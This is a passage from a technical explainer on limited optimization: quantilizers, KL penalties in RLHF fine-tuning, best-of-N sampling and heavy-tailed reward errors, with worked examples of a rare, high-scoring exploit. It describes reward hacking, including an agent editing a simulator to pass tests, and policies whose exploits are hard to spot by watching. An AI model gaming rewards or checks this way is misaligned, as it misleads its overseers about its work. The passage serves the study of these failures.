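The guarantee gives little information about how a quantilizer usually performs. That depends on how the true value of actions changes as their proxy rank rises. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a study of best-of-N sampling, describes this with a curve Q(u), the average true value of options at proxy rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring to 1 for the highest. A quantilizer's expected true value is the average of Q(u) between 1 − q and 1. In the running example, the curve rises from 0 to 1 to 2, then drops to −10 for the top hundredth of ranks.

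A quantilizer suits cases like this one, where a fairly wide band of good actions ranks below a small share of exploits. Even here, q can be too high or too low. At q = 1 the agent includes all the mediocre actions and scores 0.58, while at q = 0.01 it keeps only D and scores −10.

With other curves, no choice of q helps. Suppose B had a hidden cost of 3 and C a hidden cost of 6. The true values of A, B, C and D would then be 0, −2, −4 and −10, so a higher proxy reward would always mean a worse action. The reference would average −1.46, and every quantilizer with q below 1 would do worse. The designers would need a better proxy, because no rule for choosing among high-scoring actions could fix this one.

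An alternative design samples among the actions whose proxy reward is within some percentage of the maximum. It is less likely to admit mediocre actions but more likely to keep only exploits. With a margin of 10% in the running example, it keeps only D. The design makes more sense when designers cap the reward at a level that many ordinary plans can reach. For example, if an agent has wire and tools in front of it and gets one point for its first paperclip and nothing for making more, it can earn the full reward in many harmless ways.

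Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases the case for limited optimization on the intuition that finding a way to hack the reward takes more optimization pressure than finding the desired behaviour. The report nevertheless doesn't expect the safety benefit to justify the restrictions, because they limit an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where the proxy is right. This forecast about the trade-off doesn't contradict the theorem, but it identifies the practical problem. If the desired behaviour is as rare under the reference distribution as the exploit, a quantilizer can't reach the desired behaviour without also raising the probability of the exploit.

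### Cutting off the very top

If the worst exploits have the highest scores, discarding the highest-scoring actions too could avoid them. A 0.1-quantilizer that also excluded the top 1% of the reference would never take D. It would always take C, whose true value of 2 is the best available.

But this works only because the cost happens to be on D. Suppose D is a real breakthrough, worth its full 10, and the hidden cost is on C, at about 1.05 each time. The mean cost under the reference is still 0.2. The ordinary 0.1-quantilizer is now worth 2.8 − 0.95 = 1.85, while the version without the top 1% is worth 0.95. The designers could not tell from the proxy or the average cost which situation they were in.

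Excluding the top also weakens the guarantee by raising the general limit on hidden cost. The agent now spreads its probability over 9% of the reference instead of 10%, so an action's probability can rise by a factor of 11.1 instead of 10. The agent also gives up its highest proxy rewards.

If designers know that the proxy's errors grow quickly enough toward the top of the ranking, the policy with the best guarantee may leave out the highest-scoring actions. *Would it help to cut off the top few percent*, an answer on AISafety.info, similarly argues that leaving them out would probably make a sensible quantilizer safer, but that proving this would take many extra assumptions about the utility function or the distribution of actions.

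### Experiments with games and simulated robots

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) tested a form of quantilization in a small grid world. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and a corrupt tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. An agent using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A version of Q-learning that chose its actions through a softmax earned only slightly more true reward.

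The quantilizing agent sampled from the tiles whose apparent reward exceeded a threshold. After a million steps, its apparent reward was close to that of Q-learning and its true reward was much higher, though much more variable. This variability is to be expected, because an agent that chose evenly among the high-scoring tiles would settle on the corrupt tile half the time with one goal tile, and a fifth of the time with four. The best threshold also changed with the number of goals.

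Two years later, Carey ran experiments with human demonstrations and harder tasks. For each task, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate them.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | What the designer wanted | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
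| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

The quantilizers achieved more true reward than the maximizers on all three tasks. On Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations. People who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to hop better, so the top demonstrations were better ones to copy. Hopper quantilizers with larger values of q barely improved on imitation, and on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

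These results don't match the theory. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball has a hidden reward with an upper limit, because the designer can deduct points for trapping the ball but never adds any. Carey therefore expected quantilization to do best there. One problem is that the trained networks only approximate a quantilizer. In Pinball, lowering q didn't clearly raise the proxy reward, so the networks were not doing what the theorem describes. Scarce data may have contributed, since the top 1% of the 380 Pinball demonstrations is about four games, while the top 1% for Hopper is 38. The experiments show that maximizing these proxies was a bad idea, but they provide little evidence that quantilizing beats copying people.

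Carey also notes that Mishra and colleagues rediscovered quantilization in 2017 in work on robot planning. Their proxy was the performance that a learned world model predicted for a plan. The method kept plans close to familiar behaviour, where such a model is more likely to be accurate.

### Close relatives in language models and robots

Later experiments mostly concern best-of-N sampling, which satisfies the quantilizer's limit with q = 1/N. With language models, this means generating N responses and choosing the one that a reward model scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes how performance can decline as N grows, because the chosen response increasingly owes its high score to flaws in the reward model. The theorem allows this decline, since its limit on the expected hidden cost grows in proportion to N.

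Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point where more optimization stops raising the true reward the *hacking threshold*. They propose methods for finding it and for hedging between the proxy and the reference distribution. *Whether or Where?* shows that the average result of best-of-N depends on the reward model only through the curve Q(u). The effect of adding one more sample depends mainly on the curve's shape near rank 1 − 1/N, so going beyond a hundred samples helps only if true value is still rising around the 99th percentile. A single pool of responses of known quality is enough to estimate the average result for every N up to the size of the pool. The same pool can be used to estimate how a quantilizer would perform, because a quantilizer averages the same curve.

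Choosing randomly among several high-scoring candidates, as a quantilizer does, has had some success with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, with a verifier that scores 75 candidates for each choice. The researchers replaced the single best candidate with a random draw that favoured higher scores, and ran each setting ten times on 60 cases. A moderate amount of randomness gave better results than always taking the top-scoring candidate under both errors they tested in the robot's dynamics. The researchers call the improvement modest, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

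Quantilizers are also hard to build for difficult tasks, because finding a one-in-a-million action by sampling takes about a million draws. Training a system to produce such actions directly would avoid this, but how to do so is an open problem, according to a reply under a post from the research group Forethought. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design engineers could build.

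## What does a KL penalty do when a language model is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning avoids a quantilizer's long search for rare outputs by changing the model so that high-scoring outputs become common and a single draw is enough. This process doesn't cap how far an output's probability can rise, so developers usually add a KL penalty as a restraint.

### Where the penalty enters

The best-known procedure of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which goes roughly as follows:

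1. Developers take a pretrained model, usually after further training on examples of good answers, and keep a frozen copy. The copy is the reference π0.
2. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which response people prefer.
3. The model in training generates responses to new prompts, and the reward model scores them.
4. The training program subtracts β·log(π(x)/π0(x)) from the score of each response x.
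5. An algorithm such as PPO adjusts the model to make responses with high penalized scores more likely. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

The term in step 4, averaged over the model's own responses, is β times the KL divergence, so training maximizes E[r] − β·KL. According to *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025), the penalty is meant to stabilize training and stop the model from overfitting the reward.

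The reward model is the proxy here. It usually follows the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers the response with the higher reward.

### The tilted optimum

The policy that maximizes this objective is the exponentially tilted one,

π\*(x) = π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all the responses y.

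The proof is the same as for the softmax policy. Substituting r = β·log(π\*/π0) + β·log Z into E[r] − β·KL shows that any other policy scores lower than π\* by β times its KL divergence from π\*.

In the running example with β = 2, the weights π0·exp(r/2) for A, B, C and D are 0.500, 0.495, 0.516 and 1.484, which sum to 2.995. D therefore gets a probability of 0.496, and the other three about 0.17 each. The expected proxy reward is 5.47, the KL divergence is 1.64 nats, and the true value is −4.45.

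The penalty is this weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. When the model takes D twice as often as the reference does, D's penalized score is still 10 − 2·log 2 = 8.6. The score falls to 2.19, the level of the other actions, only when the model takes D about 50 times as often as the reference does.

| β | Probability of D | Proxy reward | KL divergence | Maximum ratio | True value |
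|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (reference) | 0.010 | 0.78 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 1.37 | 0.07 | 6.0 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.179 | 2.53 | 0.39 | 17.9 | −1.05 |
| 2 | 0.496 | 5.47 | 1.64 | 49.6 | −4.45 |
| 1 | 0.988 | 9.89 | 4.49 | 98.8 | −9.86 |

In this example, every finite β gives a lower true value than the reference. The first small step away from the reference changes the true value in proportion to the covariance between the true value and the proxy under the reference, which is negative.

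The 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 1.63 nats, almost the same as the tilted policy at β = 2, but it takes D only 10% of the time and has a true value of 0.8. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can keep it modest while raising one probability 50-fold. Kang (2026) notes in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that when rewards lie between −B and B, tilting can't raise any probability by more than a factor of exp(2B/β). Shifting the rewards in the running example to run from −5 to 5 makes this cap e⁵ ≈ 148 at β = 2, which is too high to constrain D, since its probability can rise at most 100-fold.

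### Is the reward evidence?

Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse*. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and that nobody wants a model that can generate only one text, however good. Researchers have seen milder versions, with less fluent and more repetitive output, in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

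Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted policy π\* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Training then amounts to *variational inference*, a search among the distributions the model can represent for the one closest to the posterior. The mathematics is sound but was not new. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and traces it to earlier work that treats control as inference.

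This reading usefully separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. For a dialogue system that must never curse, Korbak and colleagues suggest a target that removes every text with a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. This is ordinary conditioning on the text containing no curse. In the running example, removing D in the same way raises the true value from 0.58 to 0.69, but only developers who already know about D can do this.

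Exponentiating a reward is different, because a likelihood has to be the probability of some observation. We could invent an observation by imagining a judge who approves of D with probability 1 and of C, B and A with probabilities 0.018, 0.011 and 0.007. Applying Bayes's rule to the judge's approval gives exactly the tilted policy at β = 2. But nobody observed this approval, and the judge's probabilities come from the formula they are supposed to justify. Korbak and colleagues describe exponentiation as the standard way to turn a reward into a distribution and mention that there are others.

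Human comparisons are closer to real evidence. Suppose a person picks one response from a very large batch drawn from the reference, and the odds of picking one response over another follow the Bradley–Terry model. The chosen response then has a distribution proportional to π0·exp(r), which is the tilted policy at β = 1. On this reading, setting β to 0.05 counts the same choice twenty times.

In ordinary inference, the data and the way they arose determine how far to update, but here the developers choose by setting the penalty's strength, β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update, and a weak one as treating the observation as absolute truth. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on settings like β. With β = 1, the only value that arguably has an evidential meaning, the agent still takes D 98.8% of the time.

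The reading also takes the reward as given. A Bayesian who distrusted the reward model would hold a distribution over rewards, as the robot in *Inverse Reward Design* does. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that models can exploit flaws in a reward model, but they set that problem aside. Their argument explains well why a penalized model keeps the fluency and variety of the original, but it gives no reason to expect the model to avoid D.

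### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, the quantilizer's close relative, also favours high-scoring responses but needs no training. To find its KL divergence, rank the responses by reward, with u running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If each single response is very unlikely, u is uniform under the reference, and the highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density,

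log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n for the highest of n draws. This comes to 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had used it as if it were always exact. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence can never exceed log 2 = 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the running example, best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.24, while the formula gives 1.40. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is small, as it often is for long texts.

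Best-of-n has features of both tilting and quantilizing, as the ratio of each policy to the reference shows:

| Method | Ratio to the reference | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tilting | exp(r/β)/Z | Depends on the rewards |
| Best-of-n | n·u^(n−1) | n |
| Quantilizer | 1/q in the top fraction q, zero below it | 1/q |

The best-of-n ratio equals exp(log n + (n − 1)·log u). So best-of-n is also an exponential tilt, but it tilts by the logarithm of a response's rank instead of by its reward. Once an action has the highest proxy score, overstating that score further therefore doesn't change how often best-of-n chooses it. If the proxy scored D at 20 instead of 10, tilting by reward at β = 2 would choose D 99.3% of the time, while best-of-10 would still choose it 9.6% of the time.

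Best-of-n and the tilted policy are identical if reward is a linear function of log-rank. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) proved in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that this is the only such case for continuous rewards. The reward must have a maximum b, and the chance of scoring below any lower value l must be exp((l − b)/s) for some scale s. Best-of-n then matches the tilted policy with β = s/(n − 1).

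They also proved that the methods converge for long outputs, in the sense that the KL divergence per token between the two policies shrinks to zero. The total divergence may still grow, but more slowly than the length. The theorem assumes that each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text, that the total reward is a sum of local rewards, and that the number of samples, n, grows exponentially with length. This makes n impractically large, since a budget of 0.1 nats per token over 1,000 tokens would need e¹⁰⁰ samples, or about 10⁴³.

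### How close is best-of-n to the best trade-off?

For any given KL divergence, the tilted policy earns the most proxy reward possible, so varying β traces out the best achievable trade-off. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found a simple expression for the reward gained along that curve. Since log(π\*/π0) = r/β − log Z, averaging both sides under π\*, averaging them again under π0 and subtracting gives

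E_π\*[r] − E_π0[r] = β·(KL of π\* from π0 + KL of π0 from π\*).

In the running example at β = 2, the two divergences are 1.64 and 0.71, and the gain is 2×2.34 = 4.69.

The paper presents this as a correction to an older rule of thumb that reward grows with the square root of KL divergence, but the two agree when rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Tilting then raises the mean by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly σ·√(2·KL). This may explain why reward rose roughly in line with √KL during RLHF training, which Korbak and colleagues listed as unexplained.

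Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate the whole curve from samples of the reference model, before any training. They did this for a one-billion-parameter model summarizing Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model answering harmful prompts safely. Best-of-n stayed on or near the curve for n up to 10,000. PPO and the related algorithm GRPO fell well below the curve at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings.

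The success of best-of-n is unsurprising when rewards are normally distributed. The highest of ten draws is on average 1.54σ above the mean, and the best possible gain at the same KL divergence is 1.67σ. Best-of-n falls much further short in the running example, where best-of-10 gets a proxy reward of 2.66 and a tilted policy with the same KL divergence gets about 4.6. The tilted policy gets the extra reward by taking D 41% of the time, and its true value is about −3.5, compared with 0.74 for best-of-10. Being close to the curve therefore helps only to the extent that the proxy is right. PPO and GRPO could fall short because of slow or noisy optimization, and two tasks with fairly small models are not enough to show that the shortfall is inherent in the algorithms.

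Rare exploits can also make the estimate of the curve inaccurate. If a sample from the reference contains no D, the estimated gain at β = 2 would be about 0.32 instead of 4.69. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that a thousand samples per prompt usually suffice, but that their estimates converge slowly when β is small, which is when rare responses with very high rewards matter most.

The paper proves that the harm from an imperfect proxy depends on the exponential of its error divided by β, so relaxing the penalty magnifies large errors most. It also proves that averaging several reward models brings the result closer to what the true reward would give, and that the remaining gap is proportional to one over the square root of the number of models. This assumes that the models' errors average out to zero. If none of the models were trained on comparisons that included D, they could all overrate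 it, and averaging them would not help.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by *win rate*, the chance that a response beats one drawn from the reference. An earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues used expected reward, assumed that the reward model's squared error was small, and found best-of-n suboptimal. Sriraman and Block assume instead that the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical responses correctly. They then find that best-of-n achieves the best possible win rate if n is tuned. They argue that their setup is closer to practice, because developers train reward models on comparisons and nobody observes a true numerical reward.

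The running example easily meets their assumption, since the proxy misranks only the 2% of pairs that contain exactly one D. Best-of-10 has a true win rate of 79%, but best-of-100 has one of only 33%, so tuning n is essential. Win rate also measures only how often a response is worse, not by how much, so it would be the same if D had a true value of −10,000.

To stop performance from declining at large n, Sriraman and Block penalize the probability that a policy places above M times the reference. This penalty is more like a quantilizer's cap than a KL penalty. With M = 10, the tilted policy at β = 2 has an excess of 0.496 − 10×0.01 ≈ 0.40, all of it on D, while a 0.1-quantilizer has none. They prove that when the penalty's strength is tuned, the method keeps the optimal win rate and does not get worse as n grows.

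### How developers use the penalty now

Early RLHF systems adjusted β automatically, raising it when the KL divergence went above a target and lowering it when the divergence fell below. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, dropped the KL term. These recipes mostly reward results that a program can verify, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

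GRPO, a common choice for such training, generates a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss function. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that this move changes the penalty's effect. The usual GRPO term accurately estimates the KL divergence, but its gradient is not the gradient of that divergence. It instead pushes the model to reduce the divergence in the opposite direction, Σ π0·log(π0/π), which mainly penalizes the model for no longer doing things the reference does.

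For a single decision, the optimum under that reversed penalty is π = β·π0/(μ − r), where μ is set so that the probabilities sum to one. In the running example at β = 2, this gives D a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.50. Developers who think they have set a given KL penalty may therefore have much weaker protection against a rare exploit than they expect.

Shah and colleagues tested the variants on mathematics problems with verifiable answers, where exploits were not the concern. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, as in step 4 above, gave better results than the GRPO version. At β = 0.05, the relative improvement for Qwen2.5-7B averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training task. For Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 16% and 4%. Putting the log-ratio in the loss instead adds noise but no penalty, because its gradient averages to zero, and some of those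 runs became unstable. In both stable versions, a smaller β led to higher scores.

Developers give different reasons for dropping the penalty altogether. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, a fully open reasoning recipe from February 2025, as an early example that used plain PPO with rule-based rewards and no KL term. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which trains a model to decide how long to reason, sets β to zero because the penalty would hold back exploration. The training is meant to teach the model to answer quickly or stop reasoning early, which the original model rarely does. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the penalty because the model and its frozen reference did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs.

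The tilted optimum supports the argument about exploration. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and the only successful strategy is one that the reference uses once in a million tries. The best policy uses that strategy only about 2% of the time with β = 0.1, but more than 99% of the time with β = 0.05. The same numbers apply to a one-in-a-million way of fooling the checker, because the penalty depends only on how rare a behaviour is under the reference. A program that compares a final answer with the known one leaves little room for such tricks. A set of software tests can leave more, as in the opening example, where the agent edited the grid simulator.

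Removing the penalty can also make training less stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, without a KL term, GRPO's errors increased over training when reward came only at the end of a task. The KL term in that paper measured distance from the recent version of the model that had generated the data, rather than from a fixed reference. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty measured from a fixed reference had a similar benefit when the model generating responses lagged several updates behind the one in training.

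Without a KL term, PPO and GRPO still restrain each update by removing the incentive to change a probability by more than a set proportion. This slows the model's movement away from the reference but does not limit how far it eventually moves. If each update can raise a probability by 20%, the probability of D can go from 1% to more than half in 22 updates. Instead of using a KL penalty, developers can stop training when the KL divergence reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early in this way.

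### Effects on diversity

Korbak and colleagues valued the penalty mainly because it preserves diversity, and later work partly supports this view. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling during training without a KL term. With one, the model keeps some of the reference model's diversity but scores lower on the training task. This trade-off is worthwhile when the reference model is capable, because the diversity it preserves is useful and the model generalizes better, but a weak reference model limits the model's performance.

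The penalty cannot create variety that the reference lacks. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for both, so the tilted policy keeps them in the same proportion as the reference. If the reference uses one valid method a hundredth as often as another that earns equal reward, the tilted policy will too, at any β. But when β is small, even a small difference in reward can change the proportions greatly. At β = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of one answer's probability to another's by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000.

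GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the range of answers a fine-tuned model covers depends on the optimum, which the reward, the reference, the type of KL penalty and β determine together. Contrary to a common belief, the usual penalty does not reliably make a model settle on one kind of answer, nor does reversing the divergence reliably make it cover many. With a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, the optimum tends to be concentrated under either version. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to the objective, in this case maximizing expected reward, and notes that collapse can persist even after careful tuning.

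More varied output is not necessarily safer. In the running example at β = 2, the tilted policy takes D half the time, yet its entropy is 1.25 nats, compared with 1.07 for the reference.

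## When does a KL limit fail to prevent extreme optimization?

A KL penalty restrains a policy's average departure from the reference policy. This restraint can be too weak when a rare action does great harm, because the policy can take that action thousands of times more often and barely change the average.

### Two policies with the same KL divergence

In the running example, the tilted policy at β = 2 and the 0.1-quantilizer have almost the same KL divergence, about 1.63 nats, but the tilted policy has an expected hidden cost of 9.9, compared with 2 for the quantilizer.

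The divergence comes from different actions in the two cases. For the tilted policy, D contributes 0.496×log 49.6 = 1.93 nats, and the other three actions together subtract 0.30 because the policy takes them less often than the reference does. For the quantilizer, C contributes 0.9×log(0.9/0.19) = 1.40 nats and D only 0.1×log 10 = 0.23. KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so moving probability to a fairly common action can give the same value as moving it to a very rare one. A quantilizer limits the ratio of every action separately, so low ratios on some actions don't allow a higher ratio on another.

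### What each limit requires of the hidden cost

Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of action a, with mean k and standard deviation σ under the reference policy π0. Let w(a) = π(a)/π0(a). The expected cost under the policy π is then Σ π0(a)·w(a)·c(a), and each way of limiting w gives a different bound on it.

If no ratio exceeds R, the expected cost is at most R·k. This is the quantilizer's bound, and it requires only the mean.

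For chi-squared divergence, start from the increase in expected cost. Since Σ π0·(w − 1) = 0, subtracting k from every cost makes no difference, so

E_π[c] − k = Σ π0·(w − 1)·(c − k) ≤ √χ²·σ.

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This bound requires the variance of the cost as well as its mean.

For KL divergence, the inequality behind the robust set of an entropy bonus gives

E_π[c] ≤ s·KL + s·log E_π0[exp(c/s)] for any s > 0.

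The bound is useful only if the average of exp(c/s) under the reference is finite for some s, which restricts very large costs much more than finite variance does. If no action costs more than B, this condition holds and the expected cost is at most k + B·√(KL/2).

In the running example, k is 0.2 and σ is 1.99. The last row of the table uses the whole distribution of the cost and the best choice of s.

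| | Tilted policy, β = 2 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Actual expected cost | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Bound from the maximum ratio | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Bound from chi-squared divergence | 9.9 | 4.3 |
| Bound from KL divergence | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Knowing the KL divergence and the full distribution of costs would not be enough to tell that the quantilizer was five times safer.

Someone who knew only the mean cost could say nothing at all. Suppose the harm comes from an event that has a probability of one in a million under the reference and costs 200,000, so that the mean is still 0.2. A policy that raises this probability to 1% has a KL divergence of

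0.01×log 10,000 + 0.99×log 0.99 = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats,

about a twentieth of the figure for the two policies above. Its expected cost is 10,000 times the reference's, or 2,000. If the event had a probability of one in a billion instead, raising it to 1% would take only 0.15 nats and would multiply the expected cost by ten million.

Knowing the variance doesn't make a KL limit safe either. With σ fixed at about 2, a one-in-a-million event can cause a loss of 2,000, and a one-in-a-trillion event can cause a loss of 2 million. Raising the probability of the second event to 1% uses only 0.22 nats of KL divergence and brings the expected loss to 20,000. The chi-squared divergence of that policy is about 100 million, so a chi-squared limit would rule it out.

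These measures belong to the family of *Rényi divergences*, given by log(Σ π0·w^α)/(α − 1) for order α. Order 2 gives log(1 + χ²), infinite order gives the logarithm of the maximum ratio, and the limit as α approaches 1 is KL divergence. By Hölder's inequality, a limit on the divergence of order α bounds the expected cost if the average of c^(α/(α−1)) under the reference is finite. The exponent is 1 at infinite order and 2 at order 2, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. Brekelmans and colleagues found a matching pattern for the adversary, whose budget under a related penalty of order 2 depends on the square of the reward errors rather than their exponential.

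Some limits in use are weaker than a KL limit, though. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers total variation distance, which measures how much probability a policy moves from some actions to others. A 1% limit on that distance lets an agent spend 1% of its probability on something the reference would never do. Any finite KL limit forbids this, because the KL divergence would be infinite. However, a learned reference rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so a KL limit rarely rules out an action completely.

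### Heavy-tailed errors

The examples so far used a rare, harmful event picked by hand. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a class of reward errors produces such events without anyone choosing them. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a large value falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(sx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s. The paper's first theorem states that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution of scores, another distribution can have both an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

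The proof picks a very high score t, raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t for some constant c, and scales down everything below it to compensate. The outcomes above t each score more than t, so together they add at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t)·log(1/P(X > t)).

If the tail is exponential, with P(X > t) = e^(−t), then log(1/P(X > t)) equals t and the divergence approaches c nats as t rises. If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises while the gain in the mean remains.

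Suppose a score X has P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1, which gives a mean of 1.5. Scores above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising this probability to one in ten thousand adds 150 to the mean and uses 0.003 nats of KL divergence. Raising the probability of scores above a billion to one in ten million also adds 150, but uses only about 0.000005 nats.

The theorem carries over to language models because a model that writes one token at a time can be constructed to produce any distribution of texts, and the reward usually depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed under the reference and the true value is not, some policies have an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and a true value no better than the reference's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. *Catastrophic Goodhart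 in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post on the same results, adds that E[r] − β·KL then has no maximum. Raising β doesn't help, because the divergence can be arbitrarily small.

"Catastrophic" here means only that optimization achieves nothing, since a light-tailed true value can't fall far when the KL divergence is close to zero. If ruinous losses are also heavy-tailed, a KL limit doesn't prevent them. According to a reply under the post, the expected true value could be anything when both sides have heavy tails.

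It is less clear whether training would find such policies, since they are only one of many kinds of high-scoring policy. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed β would more likely raise both the reward and the KL divergence, which might leave room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic about methods that hold the KL divergence at a target. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. Once the exploits earn most of the reward, the system loses little reward by letting quality fall. Doing so also frees up some of the KL allowance, which the system can use to make the exploits more extreme.

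The post also warned that such a policy would be impossible to distinguish from the reference by watching its actions, because the two behave identically almost all the time. A commenter objected that training has to encounter the extreme rewards to learn from them, and that anyone checking for outliers would notice. The author changed "impossible" to "difficult", but remained concerned that future systems might work out how to earn extreme rewards without first encountering them in training. The objection seems right for current methods if developers check the highest-scoring outputs.

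### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Exponential tilting explains why. Writing V for the true value and X for the error, the tilting factor is

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β)·exp(X/β).

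When the true value V and the proxy's error X are independent under the reference, the factor exp(X/β) does not affect the distribution of V, so the policy has the same true value it would have if the proxy contained no error. For example, if V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, tilting at β = 0.5 raises the mean of each by 2. The proxy therefore rises by 4, twice the true improvement. This argument requires exp(X/β) to have a finite average at every β, which holds for normal errors but not for exponential ones.

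Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate it. The running example violates it completely, because the whole error of 20 is on the action with the lowest true value. The example's rewards take only four values, so it has essentially no tails, yet the true value still falls from 0.58 to −10 as β goes from infinity to zero.

More selection can also stop helping even when the proxy's error averages zero at every level of true value, V. Kwa and colleagues suppose that V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that the proxy has a normal error with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and no error otherwise. An extremely high proxy score then almost always comes from a response with V between −1 and 1 and a large error. They state that the average true value of such responses approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because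 the responses with V near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score, but more selection stops helping with either limit.

Kwa and colleagues use this dependence to explain an apparent conflict with experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found in 2023 that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowered true quality. The reward models Kwa and colleagues examined had light tails, so heavy tails would not explain the decline. It may instead have occurred because responses with large errors tend to be bad.

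### Selecting the top fraction

Methods other than a KL limit can fail in the same way. Kwa and colleagues also analyze an agent that picks at random among actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does when the threshold marks the top fraction q of the reference. Suppose the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of the selected actions returns to the reference's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough instead, the average true value grows without limit, or up to the maximum if there is one.

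To illustrate the difference, suppose the true value is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the error has the tail 1/x³ used above.

| Fraction selected | Proxy threshold | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3 | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.29 |
| One in a million | 100 | 0.03 |

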